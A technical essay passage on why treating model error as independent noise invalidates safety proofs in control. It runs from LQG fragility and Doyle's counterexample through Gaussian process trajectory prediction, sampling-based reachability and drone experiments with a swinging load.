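Control engineers met this problem in the 1970s with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which could represent model error only as noise. The designer assumes a linear model, describes all disturbances as Gaussian white noise, and minimizes the average of a quadratic cost. The optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate as though it were the true state.

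LQG control promised optimal performance and guaranteed stability. Harvey and colleagues, who spent five years at Honeywell trying to make it practical, wrote that these benefits had not materialized, "with few exceptions". Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and that a study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. They attribute the trouble to neglect of stability margins, the amount of model error that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames had helped develop by 1966, was still "an exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems.

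*LQG Robustness* (2008), a lecture from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on optimal control, shows how model error enters a loop that combines a filter with a feedback rule. If the model is exact, the error in the filter's estimate fades at a rate set by the filter and does not depend on the plant's state. The designer can then tune the filter and the feedback rule separately, and the poles of the whole loop are those of the two parts. If the true system matrix is A + ΔA but the filter still uses A, an extra term, ΔA times the state, drives the estimation error. The feedback rule acts on the faulty estimate and so changes the state, which in turn changes the extra term. The poles of the whole loop are then no longer those of the two parts and are hard to predict.

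### Doyle's counterexample

One could still hope that optimal designs would always tolerate some minimum amount of model error. In 1978 John Doyle, a consultant to the Honeywell team, published a two-variable example that ruled this out. The abstract of the paper, "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators", reads "There are none." The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v,

where u is the control input, y is the measurement, w is process noise of intensity W, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The algebra, which *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through step by step, gives a simple result. The command is −f times the sum of the two estimates, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the measured and the predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + W).

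Suppose the actuator delivers mu instead of u, and the filter still assumes u. The loop now has four variables, two for the plant and two for the filter. In continuous time it is stable only if all four roots of its characteristic polynomial have negative real parts, which requires every coefficient to be positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

The second is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df). As q or W increases, df increases and the permitted error shrinks toward zero. If d and f are both 10,000, an actuator that is one part in a million too strong makes the loop unstable, but one that is too weak by the same amount does not.

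The small-gain calculation explains the limit. The residual is (m − 1)u, a fixed multiple of the command u. In the nominal loop, a constant force added at the actuator shifts the command in the same direction by df times the force. The product of the gains is therefore (m − 1)df, and the loop loses stability when this product reaches 1. With q = W = 1, df is about 18, and the loop is stable for m between 0.921 and 1.056.

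With the same f, a controller that measures both states directly, without a filter, is stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is at least 4, the controller tolerates any increase in the actuator's strength and any loss of less than half. Safonov and Fan credit P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis with proving that all full-state controllers of this kind have these margins. In 1996, Doyle judged those guarantees to be "of no practical value".

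Assuming more noise makes the margin smaller in this example. Engineers had often raised the assumed process noise as an informal way to make a design less sensitive to model error. Doing so improved the filter's estimates in the gain-error example, but the estimate did not drive the actuator in that case.

### How the noise enters

Part of the extreme result comes from an unusual feature of the example. A single disturbance w pushes both states by the same amount at the same moment. Designers more commonly assume that a disturbance acts where the control acts, which here would mean on x₂ only. With this change, the limit on m becomes 1 + b/(kf), where b = √(1 + W) and k = 2 + √(2b + 2) is the filter's correction to its estimate of x₁. Because b grows faster than k, more assumed noise now raises the limit. With q = 1, the loop is stable for these values of m:

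| Noise intensity W | Noise on both states, as in Doyle's example | Noise on x₂ only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 to 1.056 | 0.908 to 1.08 |
| 10⁶ | 0.904 to 1.0002 | 0.517 to 6.05 |
| 10¹² | 0.904 to 1.0000002 | 0.474 to 167 |

At W = 1 the two designs are about equally fragile, so changing where the noise enters does not help by itself. At high intensities, if the noise acts only on x₂, the margins approach those of the controller that measures both states, which is stable for any m above 0.472. If the noise acts on both states, the loop is unstable whenever the actuator is more than 6.25 percent too strong, whatever the choice of q and W, because neither d nor f can fall below 4.

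The direction of the assumed noise determines which part of the model the filter gives less weight. If the noise enters with the control input, the filter relies less on the command and infers the actual force from the measurements, so it can detect an actuator error. Noise that pushes both states together describes a different kind of error, and increasing it does not help the filter handle a wrong actuator gain.

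Fragile designs also occur in systems other than Doyle's two equations. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture designs an LQG controller for a cart that balances a pendulum. The loop is stable at the nominal gain but unstable if the gain is slightly higher or lower, almost regardless of the cost weights. The lecture calls this an extreme case and adds that lack of robustness "is not always an issue". *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports unacceptable stability margins for pure LQG designs in the mirror alignment loops of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so it tolerated little extra delay.

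Learning a controller directly from data doesn't avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, where the optimal LQG controller is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007. Their algorithm tuned four controller parameters from 30,000 random starting points, without using the model's structure. The best controller it found had an LQG cost 8.3 percent above the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. They computed the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so the narrow range did not come from a shortage of data. They warn that a controller trained on one robot could be unstable on another of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances.

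Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on the extra cost that any learning algorithm must incur with a given amount of data. The bound depends on how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model's parameters and on how precisely the data determine those parameters. For variants of Doyle's example, learning requires a large amount of data. Small parameter errors can greatly increase the cost even in this setting, which is favorable to the noise model because the disturbances really are Gaussian and independent and only the parameters are unknown.

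### Fictitious noise

The effect of noise that enters with the control input became a standard way to repair LQG designs. Harvey and colleagues describe the procedure. Let Q₀ be the covariance of the actual process noise and B the matrix through which the control acts. While designing the filter, the engineer replaces Q₀ with

Q₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ,

where V is any positive definite matrix and ρ is a number to tune. The added noise is fictitious, because nothing in the plant produces it. As ρ increases, the stability margins tend toward those of a controller that measures the full state. The price is a less accurate estimate, since the filter is no longer optimal for the noise that is really present. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, describe an adjustment procedure of this kind that makes the whole loop behave, in the limit, as it would with full measurement.

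The procedure cannot make some plants robust. Lee and colleagues note that some systems are not robust under any controller, including certain systems with unstable zeros, which respond to a command by first moving the wrong way. MIT's cart and pendulum has an unstable zero at +5, close to its unstable pole at +5.6.

Venkataraman and Seiler extended the idea to reinforcement learning. They applied random perturbations at the plant's input during training, which improved the margins in Doyle's example and in a simplified model of a flexible structure. Larger perturbations increased robustness but worsened performance.

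These successes don't support the use of noise in a safety certificate. Fictitious noise works by changing the controller, and its size isn't based on any measured residual. In the table above, the margins come close to their full-state values only when W is around 10¹². The designer also doesn't rely on the failure probability that the noisy model implies. The evidence for robustness comes from a separate calculation of how much gain error the finished loop can tolerate.

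In a safety proof the controller is already fixed, so extra noise lowers the certified probability without adding any margin.

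## Model error that stays the same at every step

A model error can invalidate a noise-based proof even if it doesn't depend on the state. Suppose a motor always pushes harder than the model predicts, by the same small amount. An engineer who can't measure the extra push may reasonably describe it with a probability distribution. But a proof that draws a new value from that distribution at every step misrepresents the error, because the actual push stays the same.

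### One value or many

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate the problem with a one-line system:

x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k).

Here w(k) is real noise, with a new value at each step. The offset θ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². It keeps a single value for the whole run in one version of the system and takes a new, independent value at each step in the other. The two versions have identical distributions over a single step, so you can't tell which is right from one-step errors collected from many machines, one from each machine.

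They differ a great deal over many steps. Without w, and starting from x = 0, the state is the sum of all the offsets so far, each of which has shrunk by 5 percent per step since it was added.

If the offset θ is the same at every step, the state settles at 20θ, because the loop's gain for a constant input is 20, as in the small-gain calculation. Its variance is then 400σ². If the offsets are independent, their variances add, each weighted by the square of its fading factor. The weights sum to 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.3, so the long-run variance is 10.3σ². Redrawing the offset at every step therefore gives a standard deviation of 3.2σ instead of 20σ, which is too small by a factor of about six.

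The gap grows with the number of steps. After two steps the variances are 3.8σ² and 1.9σ², and after ten steps they are 64σ² and 6.6σ². The gap also depends on how slowly the effect of past errors decays. For a loop with pole a, the ratio of the long-run variances is (1 + a)/(1 − a), which is 3 for a = 0.5, 39 for a = 0.95 and 199 for a = 0.99.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the machine is unsafe when |x| is at least 1, which is 10 standard deviations of θ. With redrawing, this limit is 3.1 standard deviations of x from zero, and the machine has a 0.0018 chance of being unsafe at a given late step. That chance rises to 0.62 with a constant offset, because the limit is then only half a standard deviation of x from zero.

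If the error were redrawn at every step, every machine would spend about 0.18 percent of its time beyond the limit. With a constant offset, 62 percent of machines settle beyond the limit and stay there, and the other 38 percent never reach it.

The proof goes wrong at the drift condition, which concerns the conditional mean of the residual given the past. The past contains information about the constant error θ. Without w, the first step reveals θ exactly, and from then on the conditional mean is θ instead of zero. A correct calculation finds the failure probability for each fixed value of θ and averages over those values once, at the end, whereas the noise model averages at every step.

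### What independence does to a Gaussian process

Engineers who learn the residual with a Gaussian process can make the same mistake less visibly. A Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions: one draw from it is a complete curve, which fixes the model error at every state at once. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the errors at states x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

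where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two states must be before their errors become unrelated.

Take three steps that start from the states x₀, x₁ and x₂, and let the real noise have variance q. The covariance of the three outcomes is then:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | k(x₀, x₀) + q | k(x₀, x₁) | k(x₀, x₂) |
| Step 2 | k(x₁, x₀) | k(x₁, x₁) + q | k(x₁, x₂) |
| Step 3 | k(x₂, x₀) | k(x₂, x₁) | k(x₂, x₂) + q |

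This matrix is hard to use for prediction, because x₁ is both the outcome of the first step and the starting point of the second. The usual shortcut is to predict one step, approximate the result by a Gaussian, and feed it into the next step as though the error there were a fresh draw. That amounts to using this matrix instead:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | k(x₀, x₀) + q | 0 | 0 |
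| Step 2 | 0 | k(x₁, x₁) + q | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | k(x₂, x₂) + q |

If the state has several components, each entry is a matrix, and the shortcut leaves a block-diagonal matrix. For the constant offset, every entry k in the full matrix equals σ², and the shortcut drops the off-diagonal entries, which account for 390 of the 400 in the long-run variance.

Applying a one-step model repeatedly is popular for practical reasons. In their survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) explain that a single one-step model works for any horizon, is easier to train and needs less data. The alternative is to train a separate model for each number of steps ahead, with each model taking a longer sequence of inputs than the last.

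Hewing and colleagues simulated 20,000 trajectories of four simple systems, each of which stands in for a Gaussian process with mean 0.95x:

| System | Next state | Kernel it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.95x + θ + w | Length scale 10 |
| Additive noise | 0.95x + θ(k) + w | Length scale 0.1 |
| Uncertain gain | (0.95 + θ)x + w | Proportional to xx′ |
| Multiplicative noise | (0.95 + θ(k))x | Proportional to xx′, with length scale 0.1 |

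The trajectories spread much more widely when θ was constant. A method that assumes independence can't reproduce this difference, because the variance at any single state is the same for the constant offset as for additive noise, and the same for the uncertain gain as for multiplicative noise.

Treating the errors as independent is nearly correct when the length scale is short. The errors at two states one unit apart have a correlation of 0.995 with a length scale of 10, and about 2 × 10⁻²² with a length scale of 0.1. The noise w has standard deviation 1 in these simulations, so with the shorter length scale, successive states are usually many length scales apart and their errors are nearly independent. If the state stayed within a region much narrower than 0.1, the error would again be practically constant.

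The uncertain-gain example is the gain-error example with an unknown gain. Here θ has a standard deviation of 0.04 and w is left out. If each machine keeps its own θ, 10.6 percent of machines are unstable because their gain is above 1, and 4.9 percent fail within 100 steps when starting from x = 0.2. If θ instead changes at every step, the barrier function B(x) = x⁸ bounds the failure probability below 3 in a million over any horizon.

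### Shorter steps make the error larger

A finer simulation normally gives a more accurate answer. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found that under the independence assumption it gives a worse one. They study the system dx/dt = −ax + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. The exact long-run variance of x is β/a². A simulation that advances in steps of length h, and treats the state and B as independent at each step, arrives at

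(β/a²) · ah/(2 − ah).

With ah = 0.05, this is the constant-offset system again, and the second factor is 1/39. Halving the step length reduces it to 1/79. As the steps get shorter, the predicted spread shrinks toward zero even though the machine has not changed, because more steps mean more independent draws, which cancel more completely.

The error comes from omitting the covariance between the state and B. The starting state is independent of B, but every later state depends on B through the earlier steps. When Ridderbusch and colleagues included this covariance, the step-by-step calculation matched the exact solution.

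They also fitted a Gaussian process to nine noisy measurements of a nonlinear system and simulated 5,000 functions drawn from it, each from 150 starting points. The older method again gave a substantially different spread, and its error again grew as the steps got shorter. They conclude that earlier work of this kind has probably underestimated its uncertainty, but note that a higher measurement rate also supplies more data, which reduces the real uncertainty and may partly hide the effect.

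Hewing and colleagues list several theoretical analyses that rely on this assumption, including studies of stability and a 2019 paper on safety guarantees for planning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) still predicts uncertainty one step at a time in this way. Its algorithm decides when a trusted backup controller should overrule a learned one. Before each action, the algorithm computes a sequence of ellipsoids for the plant's future states. It permits the action only if all the ellipsoids stay in the safe region and the last one lies inside a set where the backup controller can keep the plant indefinitely.

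The formula for the ellipsoids omits the correlation between the learned function's errors at successive steps. The safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction errors stay within a multiple of the predicted covariance, so that multiple must be large enough to make up for any underestimate of the covariance. The missing correlation matters less once the remaining model error is small. In ten simulated tasks, the method violated safety constraints early in training, before the models had enough data, but had no violations by the end.

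### Keeping one function for the whole run

Hewing and colleagues describe an exact way to simulate a Gaussian process. The simulation draws x₁ from the prediction at x₀, adds that step to the data as if it had been measured, recomputes the mean and variance, and draws x₂ from the updated process. If the first draw contains a large positive error and the length scale is long, the updated process predicts a similar error at all nearby states, so the offset persists as it should. Computation grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

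A method that takes less computation draws the whole function before the run begins. It approximates the Gaussian process by a sum of fixed functions, such as cosines, with random weights. The simulation draws the weights once and then runs as though the resulting function were the plant. For the uncertain gain, the single function x is enough, and its weight is θ. For the other systems, Hewing and colleagues used ten cosines and got results almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Complex applications typically need hundreds or a few thousand functions.

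Both methods need many simulated runs, which can take too long for a controller that replans several times a second. Hewing and colleagues therefore also propose a direct formula that keeps the off-diagonal covariances but evaluates them along the average path. The formula is almost perfect for the constant offset but makes significant errors for the uncertain gain. This is because the average path decays toward zero, where a gain error has no effect, so the formula doesn't account for the machines whose state grows.

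Ridderbusch and colleagues derive a similar formula for continuous systems, and it too follows a single average path. Near an unstable equilibrium, sampled trajectories split into two groups that move apart, and a single Gaussian can't represent both.

If 10 of 1,000 sampled functions lead to a failure, the engineer can estimate that 1 percent of machines fail. This estimate relies on the machines varying as the Gaussian process describes, and the engineer usually chooses that description for convenience.

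### How many functions are enough

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a safety guarantee for a plant that is not drawn at random from any distribution. They sample enough functions that at least one almost certainly lies close to the true model error everywhere. A controller that is safe for every sampled function, with a margin for the distance between the closest one and the true error, is then safe for the plant.

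The theorem needs a known upper bound on the true function's kernel norm, a number that measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel. The proof has three steps:

- A random function from the process with mean zero stays within ε of zero everywhere with some probability, which they write as exp(−φ(ε)).
- The true function lies away from the center of the process, which lowers the chance of landing near it by at most a factor exp(−C). Here C is an upper bound on half the squared kernel norm of the distance between the true function and the predicted one.
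- Each sample therefore lands within ε of the true function with probability at least p = exp(−C − φ(ε)), and N independent samples all miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ.

It follows that at least one sample is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ or more if

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − p).

The other half of δ covers the possibility that noise in the data led to a wrong C.

The gain-error example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the process draws gain errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the engineer knows only that the true gain error is at most 0.07 in size. The kernel norm of 0.07x is 0.07/0.04 = 1.75, so C is 1.75²/2 = 1.53. A drawn gain error lies within 0.005 of zero with probability 0.0995, and multiplying this by exp(−1.53) gives p = 0.0215. The calculation uses no data, so all of δ can go to the sampling, and 212 draws are enough for 99 percent confidence that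 at least one lies within 0.005 of the true gain error. If the true gain error is 0.07, that range is 0.065 to 0.075.

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of samples in this example because only one number is unknown. For general functions, the number of samples rises faster. With Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential, the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

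A second theorem turns the samples into a reachable tube, a sequence of sets that contains the plant's state at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a hard limit w̄ on the real noise and a constant L such that two copies of the plant at a distance d are at most Ld apart one step later. The algorithm simulates all the sampled functions and draws a ball around each simulated state. In one dimension the radius after k steps is

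(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

The sampled functions stay fixed for the whole run, and only the small remainder ε may take a new worst-case value at each step. Even so, the balls can grow quickly. In the gain-error example, with L = 1.02, ε = 0.005 and no noise, the radius is 0.12 after 20 steps and 1.56 after 100. The tube is then wider than the safe region, so the method correctly does not certify the system. It would also fail to certify a safe machine if the engineer had no better bound than L = 1.02.

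Prajapat and colleagues tested the tube on a simulated car making a sudden lane change. They learned the unknown part of the model, a function of heading and steering angle, from 45 noise-free measurements. They then computed tubes for 51 steps, or about three seconds, at 99 percent confidence, using 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. The tube became tighter as the number of samples increased, and with enough samples it fitted inside the track.

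The comparison method applied a worst-case error bound separately at each step. Its ellipsoids grew exponentially and were extremely wide after 14 steps. Ignoring the link between successive errors makes a probabilistic prediction too narrow, because errors treated as independent tend to cancel. It makes a worst-case prediction too wide, because the proof has to allow sequences of errors that no single function could produce.

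In the second test, a controller had to bring a simulated pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. Seventy samples were enough for the required 99.9 percent confidence. That count implies about 9 percent of the samples landed within the tolerance, so the 36 measurements had already determined the function closely. The controller met all its constraints. Each update took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the 15-millisecond control step, so the controller would have been too slow for a real pendulum of this kind.

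As the pendulum moves, the controller discards sampled functions whose predictions differ too much from the latest measurement. An independent-noise model can't be narrowed this way, because past measurements don't change its prediction of the next error.

Two parts of the guarantee are open to doubt. In their experiments, Prajapat and colleagues estimated the probability of a close sample by counting instead of using a proved bound. They also assumed a limit on the kernel norm, which no finite set of measurements can confirm because the function may behave differently between the measured points.

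In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a controller that learns while it operates. They call the required number of samples a conservative worst case and report that far fewer are enough in practice. They also tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 control decisions per second. For this test, they replaced the Gaussian process with a few neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and required the controller to be safe according to every network. The car improved on its initial driving and stayed within its safety limit throughout. A version that used only the networks' average had worse collisions during training.

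### Two meanings of "99 percent safe"

A figure of 99 percent can mean that every machine fails in 1 run in 100. It can also mean that 1 machine in 100 fails in every run. A proof that redraws the model error at each step gives a figure of the per-run kind, and a calculation that draws the error once gives the per-machine kind. For a randomly chosen machine on its first run, the risk is the same, but the two meanings soon lead to different results:

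| | Every machine fails in 1 run in 100 | 1 machine in 100 fails in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the first run | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Risk on the second run after a safe first run | 1 percent | none |
| Chance that a machine completes 100 runs safely | 37 percent | 99 percent |
| Machines out of 1,000 that fail within 100 runs | about 634 | about 10 |

The per-run figure is useful to someone who operates a single machine for a long time. The operator can expect about one failure per 100 runs, keep spare parts, and decide whether each run is worth the risk. Test runs before delivery would not help, because a machine that passes is no safer than an untested one.

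A manufacturer, insurer or regulator responsible for many machines could use the per-machine figure. The manufacturer could run each machine once under controlled conditions and withhold the 1 percent that fail. The figure is less useful to the buyer of an untested machine, because that machine is either always safe or never safe.

If only one such machine exists, the 99 percent reflects the engineer's beliefs about an unknown constant, not a share of a population of machines. It changes if the engineer chooses a different distribution. One alternative is to assume only that the constant lies in an interval and require safety for every value in it.

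Machines can have both kinds of risk. Suppose 0.5 percent of machines always fail and the others fail in 0.5 percent of their runs. The first-run risk is again about 1 percent. A successful first run rules out a permanent defect and lowers the risk to 0.5 percent. Further successful runs don't lower it any more.

Some guarantees state the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Vignola and colleagues limit the expected cost of an episode, averaged over the real noise for the one true plant. They prove that this limit holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Goodall uses ε for the chance that noise and disturbances cause a failure, and δ for the chance that the learned model is badly calibrated.

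In the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, δ bounds the probability that no sampled function is close to the truth. The plant is fixed, and the probability comes from the noise in the training data and the computer's random draws, not from variation between runs or machines. Up to 1 analysis in 100 can go wrong in this way, and a machine certified by such an analysis could fail in every run.

A successful first run is also weak evidence that later runs from different starting states will be safe. The plant with the gain error stays safe for 100 steps when started from 0.1 but not from 0.2.

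## Hidden dynamics and errors that depend on the past

A constant offset lasts for the whole run, but other errors persist for a while and then change because they come from a moving part that the model leaves out. For example, a drone may carry a load on a cable while its model describes only the drone. A model may treat a flexible robot arm as rigid and so omit the vibration after a sudden stop. A motor may need several control steps to deliver the commanded force, so the force at each step depends on earlier commands.

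In all these machines, two runs can reach the same visible state (the values of every variable in the model) and still have different residuals. The load may be pulling the drone left in one run and right in the other. The direction of the pull can usually be inferred from the run's history, but not from the present visible state alone.

### A load on a cable

A load on a 1-meter cable completes a swing in about 2 seconds (2π√(1/9.81)), so a controller running at 100 steps per second has about 200 residuals per swing. These residuals lie on a smooth curve. The load pulls one way for about 100 steps, then the other way for the next 100.

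To see the effect on a proof, take the nominal model 0.95x again and let the load add the residual

r(k) = 0.07 cos(2πk/200 + φ).

The phase φ depends on where the load was in its swing when the run began. For now, we assume that the machine's motion doesn't affect the load.

Over many runs with random phases, the residual at any one step has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the engineer draws w independently from this distribution at each step and starts at x = 0, the model becomes unsafe within 1,000 steps with probability below 1 in 100,000. On the plant, x settles into an oscillation between −1.19 and 1.19, and every run becomes unsafe within 200 steps.

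The loop forgets a push after roughly 20 steps, and the load keeps pushing the same way for five times as long. The slower the swing, the more its pushes accumulate:

| Cable length | Steps per swing at 100 Hz | Spread of x divided by spread of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 99 m | 2,000 | 20.0 |
| 1 m | 200 | 17.1 |
| 6 cm | 50 | 7.6 |
| 1 cm | 20 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 mm | 10 | 1.7 |

The ratio is 3.2 for independent noise, whatever its distribution. The noise model therefore gives the right spread for a 1-centimeter cable, but overestimates it for a shorter cable and underestimates it for a longer one. With a 1-meter cable, the load acts almost like a constant offset, which has a ratio of 20.

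### The right distribution at every state

An engineer might try to fix this by fitting a separate residual distribution for each state. Suppose the engineer logs the machine after its swing has become steady, in a place where crossing the limit does no harm. For each x, the log contains exactly two residuals, equally often. At x = 0, the residual is 0.0375 when x is rising and −0.0375 when x is falling.

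A model that picks one of the two by coin toss has the correct distribution at every state. With B(x) = x², the average next value of B given x is

0.998x² + 0.0014,

so the drift condition seems to hold everywhere with β = 0.0014. For runs that start at 0, η is 0, and the certificate over 100 steps is 86 percent.

The coin-toss model is safer than the plant. In the model, each toss moves x one place forward or backward along its swing, and x reaches the limit only when one side of the coin leads by 32, which happens in 0.3 percent of 100-toss runs. In the plant, x only moves forward along its swing, so every run that passes through 0 is unsafe 32 steps later.

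The proof fails at the step that replaces the whole history with the present state. At x = 0.5, the plant's B goes up by 0.035 if x is rising and down by 0.033 if x is falling. These average to an increase of 0.001, which β allows. But in a run where x is rising at this step, x is still rising at the next one, and B keeps growing by far more than β until it crosses the limit. The fitted distribution correctly gives how often each residual occurs across all visits to x = 0.5, but not the probabilities for the next step of a run that has just come from 0.47.

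In this example, adding the previous state to the model removes the problem, because two successive values of x show which way it is moving, and that determines the residual. With noisy sensors and several hidden variables, the model would need a longer history.

### Learned residual distributions on a drone

Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, tested a state-dependent noise model on a real quadrotor, including flights with a swinging load. They wanted a middle way between bounding the worst disturbance, which makes a controller overly conservative, and predicting a single residual for each state, which ignores how much the residual varies. Ryan Cosner also led the quadruped study described earlier.

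Their method uses a conditional variational autoencoder to learn the distribution of the residual d given the state x. The autoencoder's neural networks take the state and a randomly drawn code and output a Gaussian distribution for d. Averaging over many codes gives a mean μ(x) and a covariance Σ(x). In a simulated test with a known state-dependent distribution, about three minutes of data were enough to learn both closely.

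Cosner and colleagues suggest that the codes could represent hidden variables such as time delays. However, the controller draws new codes at every update using only the current state, even though a real load can't jump to a new angle between updates.

The safety condition uses a score h(x) that is negative in unsafe states and never exceeds a maximum M. The controller must choose actions for which

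E[h(next state) | x] ≥ αh(x),

where α is slightly below 1. The score may therefore shrink on average, but only by a small fraction per step. If the condition holds, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − (h(x₀)/M)αᴷ.

This is the earlier barrier argument with B = 1 − h/M and a slack of at most 1 − α per step. Because the expectation is hard to compute in flight, the controller enforces a stricter condition:

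h(F(x,u) + μ(x)) − (λ/2) tr Σ(x) ≥ αh(x).

Here F is the nominal model, u is the action, λ bounds the curvature of h, and tr Σ(x) is the sum of the variances. The learned mean corrects the prediction, and the learned variance adds a margin. An onboard computer updated the mean and covariance 100 times a second from 200 sampled codes and solved for the action 300 times a second. The training data came from about two minutes of piloted flight. A pilot who can see the load may react to it, which also affects the data.

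In the first hardware test, the researchers dropped the drone from a hover at about 2 meters and relied on the safety condition to stop it before the ground. They ran at least 50 trials with each of four controllers:

- The standard controller, which assumed that the nominal model was exact, became unsafe almost immediately.
- A controller that used one constant mean and covariance for all states satisfied the safety constraint.
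- A controller that used ordinary regression to predict a single residual for each state, with no margin for scatter, also satisfied it.
- The controller with the learned distribution behaved almost exactly like the regression controller.

The model error in this test, which came from thrust and airflow near the ground, was nearly a fixed function of the state. Cosner and colleagues conclude that regression is enough for errors of this kind.

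In the second test, the drone fell while moving sideways and carrying a 0.55-kilogram load that its model left out. The researchers adjusted h to keep the load off the ground too. The load sometimes swung to nearly 90 degrees, and neither controller could measure its position or speed. In results averaged over 14 trajectories, the controller with the learned distribution had no safety violations. The regression controller failed, including once from a starting position where the other controller succeeded.

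This is good evidence that a noise description can help even when the error isn't noise. The load could pull in several directions at each visible state, and regression averaged these pulls into one prediction that was often wrong. The learned variance reflected how large the pulls could be, and the margin based on it protected the drone against a pull in any direction, including one that lasted many steps.

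The comparison doesn't show that the margin had to depend on the state, because the regression controller had no margin at all and the researchers didn't fly the controller with a constant covariance in this test. They would need to test that controller too to support their claim that the learned stochastic model "is necessary to ensure safety in such noisy cases". The fourteen safe flights also rule out only failure rates above 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

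### What the theorem guarantees for the flights

The theorem explains little of this success because its probability bound is weakest for long flights, even when the residual is random. Before the hardware tests, Cosner and colleagues simulated a drone with a Gaussian residual whose variance at ground level was 51 times its variance high in the air. Each run lasted 2 seconds at 333 Hz, or 666 steps, with α = 0.9975.

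The score h(x₀) can't exceed M, so the bound on the exit probability is at least

1 − 0.9975⁶⁶⁶ = 0.81.

The theorem can therefore guarantee no more than a 19 percent chance of a safe run. A 95 percent guarantee would last only 20 steps, or 0.06 seconds. Extending it to the full 2 seconds would require an α of at least 0.99992, which would make the controller much more cautious.

The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose, partly because it ignores the small variance along most of the path. The controller with the learned distribution performed much like one that knew the true distribution. It was less cautious than the controller with a constant covariance and more robust than the one based on regression.

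With the slung load, α was 0.995, so at 300 steps per second the theorem could guarantee at most a 22 percent chance of safety over one second. The theorem also requires each residual to be drawn from a distribution that depends only on the present state, and the load violates this. Cosner and colleagues write that the disturbances "appear to be random" because they depend on the states visited earlier. The flights are therefore evidence about the controller's performance, but the theorem's probability has been neither measured nor proved for the drone with its load.

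### When hidden motion becomes noise

Some deterministic hidden variables act like noise. One example is a hidden number y between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its integer part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If the residual is c(2y − 1), it lies between −c and c, and the only randomness is in the starting value of y.

The correlation between two of these residuals halves with each step between them. Adding up n residuals gives a variance of about

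n(c²/3)(1 + 2(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …)) = nc²,

which is three times as much as independent residuals of the same size would give. In the loop 0.95x, the variance of x is 2.8 times as large as with independent residuals. An engineer who sets the noise variance to c² instead of the one-step value c²/3 gets nearly the right spread.

Yet each residual here determines the next one exactly, because y(k) can be computed from r(k). The noise model is therefore wrong about each step, although it is nearly right over many steps. The drift condition applies to single steps, so it can't justify the noise model, and the justification has to come from a limit theorem about whole runs.

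Climate science has used this kind of reasoning since Hasselmann's *Stochastic climate models* (1976) proposed treating weather as random forcing on the climate. Weather changes within days, while sea temperatures and ice cover respond over months, years or longer. Over a period between these timescales, the ocean receives many nearly unrelated pushes from the weather but hardly changes. By the central limit theorem, the sum of these pushes is close to Gaussian, and its variance grows in proportion to time. Hasselmann gives the growth rate as the integral of the weather's covariance over all time lags, or equivalently as the strength of the forcing at very low frequencies.

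The method requires the hidden variable to be many times faster than the loop, with forcing that is equally strong at all frequencies between the two time scales. The loop 0.95x at 100 Hz responds within about 0.2 seconds, but the load takes 2 seconds to swing, so the hidden variable is ten times slower than the loop.

### The limit theorem

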